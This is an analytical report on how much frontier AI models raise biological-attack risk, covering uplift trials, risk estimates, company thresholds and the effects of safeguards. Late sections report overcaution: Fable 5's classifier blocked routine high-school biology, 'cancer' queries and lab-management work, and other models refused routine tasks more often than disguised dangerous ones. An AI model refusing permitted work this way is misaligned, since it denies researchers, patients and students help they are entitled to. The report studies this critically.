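Trained scientists may have a lower uplift ratio than novices but still gain more in absolute terms. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the same may be true of states and similarly well-funded groups, because they can combine even a modest improvement with specialist staff, unpublished data and advanced equipment.

Most of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, which the company publishes with its models to describe their capabilities and risks. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. None of them had worked on biological weapons or defences against them. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

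The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. Every protocol still had critical failures, and the best one had two. Counting only complete successes would therefore have given zero for every group and hidden the improvement.

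Mythos Preview also attempted the task without a biologist and averaged 4.0 critical failures over five runs. So on this written task, the biologists' training added little on average to what the model could do alone. Their training would presumably matter much more in a laboratory.

A later exercise, for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, compared specialists with other biologists. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of whom worked in the relevant area, with people skilled in using language models. It asked each pair to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

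When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September, with two specialist teams and three generalist ones, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With only five or six teams in each exercise, one unusually good team can change the order. Both exercises suggest that a model can make up for much of a trained biologist's lack of specialist knowledge. But every team had the model, so the graders could only estimate the time it saved, not measure it against teams working without it.

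Opinions differ on whether experts or novices get more from the same model. Experts who tested Mythos Preview reported that it helped most with subjects the user knew least about, though one cautioned that people may be worse at spotting errors outside their own field. After testing Mythos 5 on chemistry, Anthropic concluded that users with more expertise got more capable help. The tests of Mythos 5.1 partly explain the difference, because users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while the others carried those errors into their plans. A model can therefore give a novice more new information even when an expert gets more usable information from it.

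Individual experts disagreed widely too. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemists rated Mythos 5.1's help at 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a third at 0. The biologists' median was 2, meaning it saved them meaningful time. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing a new weapon and improve their chances of success, but could not replace most world-class specialists.

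None of this evidence compares how trained scientists perform in the lab with and without a model. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 improve a common laboratory method over several rounds of real experiments, but this tested the model's ideas, not how much better scientists perform with it. METR expects trials with experts to be substantially harder than the Boston trial, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. As a result, researchers know least about the people who might be able to do the most with a model's help, including experts like those in Anthropic's September case studies.

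### What it would take to estimate the share of users

No published study estimates what share of a chatbot's users could do something dangerous, or any other significant laboratory work, only because of the model. The trials measure how volunteers perform when researchers give them a task and sometimes a laboratory, while usage logs show which users ask for help. An estimate would have to combine both kinds of data with the number of users who have access to a laboratory and materials, which neither source measures.

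For each group of users, the calculation multiplies the group's share of all users by the share of its members who have a laboratory, the share of those members who ask the model for help, and the share of those who ask who succeed only with the model. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Untrained users | Trained biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all users | 99% | 1% |
| Of these, have a laboratory and materials | 0.1% | 50% |
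| Of these, ask for help with the task | 1% | 20% |
| Of these, succeed only with the model | 5% | 15% |
| Result per million users | about 0.5 | about 150 |

On these numbers, about 150 users in a million gain a new ability. Nearly all of them are trained biologists, most of whom presumably want it for ordinary research. If the estimate also includes people who could gain but have not asked, by leaving out the row for asking, it rises to about 50 untrained users and about 750 trained ones in a million.

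It's important to keep the groups separate because the people with laboratories are also the most likely to ask and to benefit. Across all users, 0.6% have a laboratory, 1.2% would ask and 5.1% would succeed only with the model. Multiplying these averages gives about four users in a million, roughly one fortieth of the right answer.

A company could fill in most of the table by surveying a random sample of account holders about their training and laboratory access, and following the same accounts over time to see who asks. The last row needs separate trials for trained and untrained people. Those trials would have to use the safeguards that the public faces, since results from models without classifiers show what users might gain if they got past the classifiers. Even then, a trial would give only a range for the share of people who succeed with the model but would fail without it, for the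 same reasons as in the cell-growing task. Anyone who uses uplift to estimate the overall risk has the same problem.

Such trials are slow but not especially expensive. Four people worked on the Boston trial for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while its participants were still doing their lab work. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one leading set of biology test questions, and says the main shortage is of people who can run such trials. It proposes running about two a year alongside the quicker tests that companies do before each release.

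## Does a tiny share of users mean a tiny risk?

A tiny share of users can still create a large risk if a model makes those users much more likely to succeed and a success would kill many people. Expected harm, the average harm over all the ways events might turn out, combines these factors:

expected extra harm = users × share who intend mass harm × added chance of success × harm per success

The added chance of success is a form of uplift, in percentage points instead of as a ratio.

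Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 1.2 billion users and that one in ten million of them, or 120 people, intends mass harm. If the model adds one percentage point to each of those people's chance of success, the expected result is 1.2 extra successful attacks. If it adds a hundredth of a point, the share of users is the same, but the expected result is 0.012 extra attacks, or roughly a one-in-80 chance of a single extra attack.

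The harm from a successful attack varies even more. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. An attack with a 20% chance of starting an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people would kill 500,000 on average.

| Added chance of success | Extra deaths at 5 per success | Extra deaths at 500,000 per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 6 | 600,000 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 0.06 | 6,000 |

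The largest figure is ten million times the smallest, though both are based on the same 120 people. The largest would require at least one deliberate release of an epidemic virus, and nobody has seen one, so some of its inputs are probably far too high for today's world. But a usage log can't show which ones, because at best it helps estimate the first two factors.

A model could change more than the chance of success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a proposal for setting common limits on AI risks, uses a similar formula that multiplies the number of attacks a year by the chance of success and the harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the number of attacks into attackers and attempts, and estimates all four factors for nine kinds of cyberattack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, and no single factor accounted for most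 of the increase. If the same is true in biology, a model that makes attacks look easier could also increase the number of people who try.

### An estimate for lone attackers

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, has published a detailed estimate of how likely it is that a lone attacker will start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people (Righetti, 2025, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*). "Lone" here includes groups of up to five that no state or terrorist organisation directs.

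Righetti starts with the general population, not chatbot users, and groups people by training. To count science graduates, for example, he multiplies the roughly 435,000 people who earn science degrees in the United States each year by about 25 year-groups, removes those who could not afford the equipment, and scales the result up to the world. This gives about 20 million people.

He then compares today's risk with a scenario in which AI systems have passed two tests. In the first, a trial finds that AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the second, expert judges rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Where a cell below has two numbers, the second is for this scenario. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

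| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Of these, could overcome the practical obstacles outside one | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Annual chance of a successful release | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.03% → 1.0% |

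Righetti estimates that a release has about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, and that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average. He takes the death toll mainly from studies of natural epidemics. He runs the calculation 100,000 times, drawing each input from a range of values, so his totals differ slightly from what the table would give.

The annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The additional 12,000 deaths amount to about $100 billion at the value US agencies place on a life. These annual figures average many years without an epidemic, when nobody would die, with a rare year in which a very large number of people would. Strictly, an expected value is a mean, but 2,000 and 14,000 are medians of the simulated results. The means would be several times higher because the results include a few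 enormous death tolls.

In this calculation, even a tiny share of people can matter. If people who would fail are as likely to try as people who would succeed, the baseline figures imply about 2.6 attempts a year among 220 million people, or one person in 83 million. Laboratory biologists make up less than 0.1% of the population in the table but account for about three quarters of the baseline risk. In the AI scenario, science graduates become the largest source of risk because there are so many of them.

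### Which inputs matter most

The result depends most on how many people would try, which is also the input with the weakest evidence. Righetti estimates that between 0.03 and 3 in every million laboratory biologists would try each year, a hundredfold difference. He names this rate and the chance of an exceptionally deadly epidemic as the main sources of uncertainty in the baseline.

To estimate intent, Righetti compared several kinds of evidence. A database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. A separate review of cases found about two science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have got one, which suggests a rate of about 0.01 per million a year. If epidemic terrorism is about as common as plots against US presidents, the rate would be 0.1 per million. Experts and forecasters in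 a survey gave answers of up to 100 per million, some of which he considered unreasonably high. His figure of 0.03 per million for science graduates is a judgement based on these sources.

Righetti also assumes that easier attacks would attract more attackers, so he doubles the rate for everyone without a laboratory PhD. Without that doubling, the annual risk of an epidemic in the table's AI scenario would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the increase therefore comes from an assumption about motivation that no laboratory trial could test. The assumption is plausible, but the rate could as easily stay the same or rise fivefold.

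Raising one input alone has a limited effect. If only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only the rate at which they try rises to one per million, expected deaths stay below about 33,000 a year. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and supplied their own. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% a year to 0.6% in the same scenario, and their expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers before giving their own, so their estimates are weaker support for those numbers than they seem. Some reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap.

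The scenario also assumes a capability that researchers have not yet demonstrated. The Boston trial found no gain in novices' success at the core tasks with mid-2025 models, and nobody has published a trial that meets the first test. The figure of 12,000 deaths is an estimate of what would follow if models had that capability and no safeguards.

### What experts and forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a larger survey, which covered human-caused epidemics in general. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments.

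Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, this would put the experts' estimate for 2028 at 1.5%.

Later results make that reading doubtful. For a second survey, the institute asked 77 people to estimate the chance of an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage. Parry and colleagues report that the median estimate was again 0.3%, although o3 had passed the virology test months earlier. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different, but it suggests that forecasters give a real test score less weight than a hypothetical one.

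In the second group, 65 people also answered again after learning the results of the Boston trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% without, their median was 0.7%. This was only about double their original median, despite the fivefold difference in laboratory success, presumably because they thought other obstacles would remain.

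Respondents disagreed widely around these medians. In the first round of the second survey, a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. "Human-caused" also included laboratory accidents, so we can't read the 0.3% as the risk of an attack.

The first survey also does not independently confirm Righetti's estimate, since he used its answers as one of his inputs. The institute recommended the five superforecasters who reviewed his work, partly because of their responses to that survey. People who considered the same evidence reached similar medians, but they could all be wrong in the same direction.

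The risk that experts forecast from a capable model depended heavily on safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert in the first survey put the annual risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

### Why so few attacks have succeeded

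Sceptics point to how few people biological terrorism has killed. From 1970 to 2019, most terrorist attacks with biological agents used anthrax, salmonella or ricin, and together they killed nine people, according to a review that Righetti cites. The anthrax letters killed five of the nine. No terrorist has successfully used a pathogen that spreads from person to person. States have killed more people, including hundreds through Rhodesia's chemical and biological warfare programme in the 1970s, but they had resources that a lone chatbot user lacks.

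Few attackers have wanted a weapon that causes an epidemic. An epidemic would kill the attacker's own supporters, and it is a poor way to draw attention to a political demand. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, such as chemicals and anthrax. Someone who simply wants to kill many people can use explosives, which are easier to make and more predictable.

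Those who did try usually ran into practical problems. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. After several attempts at biological weapons failed, it turned to the nerve agent sarin. Individuals have fewer resources. Ten of their 48 recorded attempts to acquire a biological agent succeeded, but acquiring an agent is only part of an attack. Many lone attackers also give themselves away. In one study, 26% had revealed specific intentions beforehand.

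Most would-be attackers also give up early. Righetti estimates that of those who spend a month on such a project, about a third continue for three months and 8% for a year. From the survey answers, he calculates that about 85% of the successes among science graduates would come from people who persisted for at least six months. The typical attacker would have stopped long before then, so a model would have to speed up the work a great deal to help them.

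*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues that public debate has focused too much on information, which is usually needed only early in a project. An attacker must still obtain materials, equipment and laboratory skills, then make and release the agent. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues also found no study linking better access to information through a language model to success at the later steps.

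An attacker has to complete every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that even very large gains at the information stages may do little to raise that overall chance while the physical stages remain difficult, as in the earlier example of a novice with a good plan but little laboratory skill.

Finally, few of the people who want to use a biological weapon have the skill to make one. In the table of Righetti's figures, about 2.6 people a year would try, but someone with both intent and ability would appear only about once in 130 years. On this view, the small share of users who ask about weapons is reassuring because nearly all of them would fail with or without a chatbot.

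Some of the evidence behind the sceptical case is now dated. Peppin and colleagues concluded that current models posed no immediate risk, but they relied on studies of models from 2023 and early 2024. Later models have helped novices much more with written tasks. The argument about physical work has held up better. But the history of attacks comes from a period when attackers had no such help, so it may not show what they could do with a capable model.

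### How much can a short record rule out?

Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic are less reassuring than they seem. The chance of such a run would be about 93% if the annual risk were 0.15%, and still about 61% if it were 1%. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% for the annual risk. The record therefore shows that deliberate epidemics are not frequent, but it hardly helps us tell Righetti's baseline from his AI scenario.

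A long record of attempts would be more useful, but the public one is incomplete. Authorities may keep foiled plots secret, and people who abandon a project may never be noticed. Public sources list about eight US incidents involving ricin this century. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it, over 30 times the public rate. Their estimate is an opinion, and ricin doesn't spread between people, but it shows how much a count of public cases could miss.

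There is also evidence that a lack of skill stopped some attackers. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill large numbers of people, and its attempts at biological weapons may have failed partly because of contaminated equipment. Some people think Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician who killed people with mail bombs, might also have turned to biological weapons if modern biology had been more accessible to him. We can't infer from such guesses how many other people like this there are. But if even a few had the motive and failed for lack of skill, then successful attacks are rare partly because they are difficult, and AI might reduce that difficulty.

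The 2001 anthrax letters support both sides. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that, according to investigators, the perpetrator had specialist knowledge and access to highly sophisticated equipment. A sceptic can cite the case to show how much expertise even a small attack required. But it also shows that one person can have both the intent and the skill, and the suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher.

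People who want to make a biological weapon rarely have the skill to do so, which can itself be a reason for concern. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes an argument by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI, that AI could give them that skill. In the table of Righetti's figures, someone with both intent and ability appears about once every 130 years at baseline and once every 18 years in the AI scenario. Karnofsky and the sceptics agree that such people are rare without AI, but disagree about how much practical ability a model can supply.

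The risk depends partly on how many obstacles a model removes. Suppose a project has three steps, each with a 10% chance of success, so the overall chance is 0.1%. Raising one step to 50% increases the overall chance to 0.5%, but raising all three increases it to 12.5%. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns an AI system for designing proteins, cites a 2020 mathematical analysis by Sandberg and Nelson to make this point. It judges, subjectively, that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier. The sceptics could still be right if one physical step stays close to impossible, because the overall chance would then stay small.

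The number of people who intend harm can also change faster than a historical average suggests. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) says that more non-great-power wars would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. A company that found that one in ten million users had harmful intent this year could therefore find several times as many after a war or a widely publicised attack, even if its model had not changed.

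On present evidence, the annual risk from lone attackers is probably low, but it could still matter because an attack could kill so many people. Righetti concludes that the baseline risk is well below other public health priorities. In his AI scenarios, he recommends targeted safeguards and warns against overreaction. That seems reasonable as long as laboratory trials continue to find small effects. If a trial with newer models found a large effect, that should change the assessment more than any new count of users would.

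### When a small share is reassuring

A small share is good evidence of a small risk when the harm each person can do is limited. Suppose no attack could kill more than five people, and AI help raised the chance of a successful attack by one percentage point for each of 120 people. That would cause at most six extra deaths on average. Those deaths would matter, but one attack could not push the total into the millions. Poisons that don't spread from person to person are closer to this situation, which is another reason to count them separately from epidemic agents.

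Righetti makes a similar calculation for biological attacks that don't cause epidemics. Expected deaths would reach 1,000 a year only if there were more than ten such attacks annually, each killing over 100 people. He considers that unlikely, especially since governments would respond after the first few. The main exception is anthrax spread on a very large scale. A 1993 US government estimate put the possible death toll from such an attack on Washington at 130,000 to 3 million. The attack would probably require industrial production and be beyond a lone attacker. A small share of users is therefore less worrying here if they are ordinary individuals than if they are well-funded groups.

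A small share can also help because it leaves few people to investigate. A company could look closely at 120 people, warn them, close their accounts or contact the police, but it would first have to find them among 1.2 billion users. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.01% of users, reviewers would have about 120,000 accounts to read. If each reviewer read 20 accounts a day, that would keep about 27 people busy for a year. A false-positive rate of 0.5% would mean 6 million accounts and require nearly 1,400 reviewers. So individual review is practical only if the classifier flags few accounts, which depends more on its false-positive rate than on how rare attackers are.

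Review would also have to happen before the user receives the important answers, and it can't cover people who use models that keep no logs. The people it misses may be the most dangerous, because a biologist's questions are the easiest to mistake for ordinary research. In Righetti's AI scenario, the model adds about 13 percentage points to a laboratory biologist's chance of carrying out an attack, 2.6 points to a science graduate's and a quarter of a point to anyone else's. Missing one biologist would therefore add as much risk as missing five science graduates or about 50 other people.

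## Should rules depend on what a model can do or on who uses it?

AI help that would make a trained biologist much more likely to succeed in an attack would make little difference to most other people's chances. Yet AI companies mostly decide how strict a model's safeguards should be by testing the model before they know who will use it.

### How companies rate a model

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* describes four measures a company could use to decide when to tighten its safeguards. The brief comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The first measure is the risk itself, estimated as a likelihood and a severity, but such estimates are very uncertain. The second is the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. The third is how far the model would help someone complete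 a specific attack scenario. The fourth is how well the model does on tests of particular abilities, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Most companies use abilities, which are easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than computing power.

Their rules differ in wording but apply nearly the same test, which is whether the model could significantly help people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift". The wordings below date from May 2025.

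| Company | Whom the model would help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | People with a basic background in science or engineering | Online resources of 2023 |
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | Nothing specified |

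The comparison point in the last column can change the rating. Suppose that a novice writes a workable plan 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 15% of the time with today's best free model, and 17% of the time with a new model. The new model's uplift is a factor of 3.4 over the 2021 tools, but only 1.1 over today's best free model. A fixed starting year keeps a company from overlooking a large danger that built up in small steps, while an up-to-date comparison shows how much the company's own restraint would achieve, given that users could switch to another model. The Forum treats the choice as an open question. It also notes that the companies leave "significant" undefined, so two of them could test the same model and rate it differently.

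OpenAI gave its High rating to ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, without definitive evidence that it would help novices cause severe harm. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* praises this as a sensible precaution. OpenAI's next level, Critical, covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

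Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain an existing type of chemical or biological weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. CB-2 concerns new weapons whose consequences could be at least as bad as those of Covid-19.

Anthropic's revised wording of CB-2 took effect on 26 May 2026, shortly before the company released Mythos 5. The change drew attention in August, when Anthropic published its second Risk Report. As The Next Web explains, CB-2 used to cover models that could "significantly help" such attackers, and it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches CB-2 if it would let that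 team do the whole job without one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

Suppose a team already has one of those specialists, and a model cuts its project from four years to two. That is significant help, so the model would have met the old wording. On a strict reading, it doesn't meet the new wording, because it doesn't replace anyone. The difference matters in practice because Anthropic concluded in its August report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers and still fall short of CB-2.

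The commentator thezvi considers AI replacing specialists a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. He also objects to changing a threshold when a model is close to crossing it, because thresholds are meant to commit a company in advance. He expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically hasn't.

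Anthropic's treatment of Fable 5 fits the second half of that prediction. The policy says that at CB-2 the company will extend its CB-1 protections to a wider range of topics. But Anthropic had already blocked almost all biology on Fable 5, which it did not consider to have reached CB-2. The new wording therefore made less difference to users than it might seem, but it made the threshold less useful as a promise.

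Outsiders also have trouble checking which side of the line a model is on. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out how much the company's latest decision relied on exercises with human participants, which other researchers can't repeat as easily as an automated test.

Lawmakers have relied more on computing power. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply regardless of who uses the model, and they cover open-weight models too. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, and may consider how many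 businesses and individuals have registered to use it. That count measures the model's reach, so it includes all registered users, not just dangerous ones.

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a US law with the same figure for computing power. It would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, because developers may eventually need less computing power to train a dangerous model.

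### The argument that safety depends on the user

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a model is safe depends on who is using it, for what purpose and in what setting. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful website. The email may look just like ordinary marketing, and the harmful content is on the website, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write such emails would therefore also have to refuse honest businesses. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the services that filter email.

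The same difficulty arises in biology, where a vaccine researcher and an attacker could ask the question about antibodies and viral surfaces in the same words. Anthropic's products also support the argument. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The public can use Fable 5.1, which passes requests about life sciences research to a less capable model. Only vetted users can use Mythos 5.1, which answers those requests itself. A test of the underlying model would give both products the same rating, although a stranger with harmful aims would get much less help from Fable 5.1.

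A related objection is that one label burdens everybody because of a few people. In the earlier example, 120 of 1.2 billion users intend mass harm. If each user has 100 conversations a year and a safeguard blocks 1% of them, it blocks 1.2 billion conversations a year, or ten million for every person it is meant to stop. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 120 could do.

However, a rating alone doesn't block anyone. The burden on users depends on how the company responds. The company bears the burden if it guards its computers better or commissions more tests, but students and scientists bear it if the company blocks a whole subject for every user. The objection is therefore a good argument against blocking whole subjects, but a weak one against testing models. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want researchers to keep probing models for early warning of what attackers may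 soon be able to do.

The comparison with phishing is also limited because email providers can check every message, while biology has fewer reliable checks outside the model. The most important is screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, which can compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. In a separate brief on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum notes that the law does not require this screening and that some sellers don't do it. Until they all do, relying mainly on defences outside the model would be risky.

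### Why user data come too late for some decisions

A company has no usage data for a model on the day it is released. Data from an older model may be a poor guide, because people ask for different things when a model can do more. If the company waited for harmful requests to appear in its logs, it would be relying on the first attackers to be slow or careless.

Logs also record what people do under existing restrictions. Since Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, a count of the virology questions it answered that summer would have been close to zero. That count would not have shown how people would use an unrestricted Fable 5, or that the restrictions were unnecessary.

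The developer of an open-weight model has no usage log. Once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't take it back. According to the Frontier Model Forum, users can also undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the original training data, but doing so without losing useful biology is hard, and the model may infer some of what is missing from the rest. The developer's main decision is therefore whether to publish the weights, and it has to base that decision on tests.

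Theft raises a similar problem, because a thief who copies a closed model's weights can run it without the company's classifiers and will never appear in its user statistics. How much this matters depends on the threat. In 2025 Anthropic reasoned that the danger from novices came from many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft. For new weapons, one well-funded group with a stolen copy might be enough. Anthropic's policy recommends that at CB-2 the industry adopt security roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels, but the company does not commit to doing so if its competitors do not.

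For all these reasons, models need to be tested before release, but the tests can still be wrong. Novices who did much better on written tasks with a model's help gained little in the Boston laboratory trial, so a rating that relies on written tests may overstate the danger. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues for more testing but accepts that dangerous capability in biology will probably emerge gradually, without a clear threshold. It proposes that the US government require independent biological tests for any model it buys or uses, and offer some legal protection to developers who submit their models for testing and fix the problems.

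The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the non-expert threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards. This is a sensible use of an imprecise test, because a false alarm would take up some of a company's time and money, whereas a mistaken decision to publish a model's weights could not be reversed.

### What restrictions cost biologists

A restriction can affect a very small share of a service's conversations and still block most of a biologist's. Suppose that a service has one million users with 100 conversations a year each, and that 5,000 of them are biologists who spend 60% of their conversations on restricted topics. Those 300,000 conversations are 0.3% of the service's total. A company that looked only at the total would judge the effect of restricting these topics to be smaller than Wybitul's 0.85%, but each biologist would lose 60 of their 100 conversations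 a year.

The restrictions on Fable 5 came close to this. Anthropic says it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. In June 2026, a tester called seconds0 asked Fable 5 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. The classifier blocked 43 (36%), including all of the high-school biology questions, compared with 73% of the virology questions. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120. The test was small and predates the August update, but its results are consistent with Anthropic's description of the launch.

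Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, complained on X that the word "cancer" was enough for Fable 5 to treat a request as a biosecurity risk, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Another user asked Anthropic to let the model work on laboratory management software, which involved no research.

Anthropic's August update, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, mainly helped patients with questions about symptoms or test results, students, and doctors and nurses, rather than professional researchers. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. For example, if 850 of every 1,000 switches at launch affected patients and students and the other 150 affected professional researchers, ending all the switches for patients and students would reduce the total by 85% and change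 nothing for the researchers.

A Fable 5 user who is blocked still gets an answer, usually from Claude Opus 5. The researcher therefore loses the difference in ability between the two models, which can grow quickly. On a test of computer-based scientific work across several fields, Anthropic reports scores of 29.0% for Opus 5 and 24.7% for Fable 5, so the restricted model has no clear advantage. Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 52.6%. The models were tested with their safeguards on, and Opus 5 did the biology tasks whenever the safeguards were triggered, so the gap in biology could be larger or smaller than these scores suggest.

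Protein design is a specific example of what researchers may be missing. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that would attach to 12 targets, an early step in developing many medicines. Nearly 50% of the designs worked in outside laboratories, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. At those rates, a laboratory would need to test about 20 designs to get ten that work, instead of 67 to 100. These are the company's own figures, and the typical rate may come from easier or harder targets. Fable passes molecular design to Opus, so scientists without special access can't use the newer model for it.

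Other companies' models can be frustrating too. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the partners behind the BioSecBench-Refusal test, describes his daily experience with leading models in May 2026, before Fable 5 came out, as "one of frustration". In the test, models tended to refuse routine tasks more often than disguised dangerous ones, and this tendency grew stronger from biosafety level 1, for the least hazardous organisms, to level 3. People who study serious diseases are therefore likely to face the most unnecessary refusals.

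The companies acknowledge these drawbacks. Anthropic describes its blocks as "intentionally broad", and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers". Anthropic's main reason for blocking so broadly is that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they could not find elsewhere, and that skilled attackers know how to make dangerous work look routine. It also says that the alternative to a very broad classifier was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

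That is a good reason for a temporary restriction, but it means programmers and office workers got the model sooner partly because biologists went without much of it. The decision might still have been right, depending on how much danger the blocks prevented and how much research they delayed. The small share of users who ask about biology doesn't measure either.

### Checking who the user is

If the harm depends on the user, a company can try to find out who the user is. Under Wybitul's proposal, biologists and security specialists first divide a sensitive field into small pieces of knowledge and grade each by risk. In Wybitul's example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer, a classifier assigns it to a category, and the system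 checks whether the user has the right credentials. If not, the system can refuse and explain what the user needs. If the classification is uncertain, the system can record the exchange for closer review.

The proposal's effect on legitimate users depends on how a company applies it. If the company asks for credentials only when the model would otherwise have refused, legitimate users lose no access and can gain some. This need not help attackers, as long as the checks are strict enough. If the company also requires checks for topics that are currently open, it can stop people from splitting a harmful request into ordinary-looking questions, but everyone else who asks about those topics has to go through the check too.

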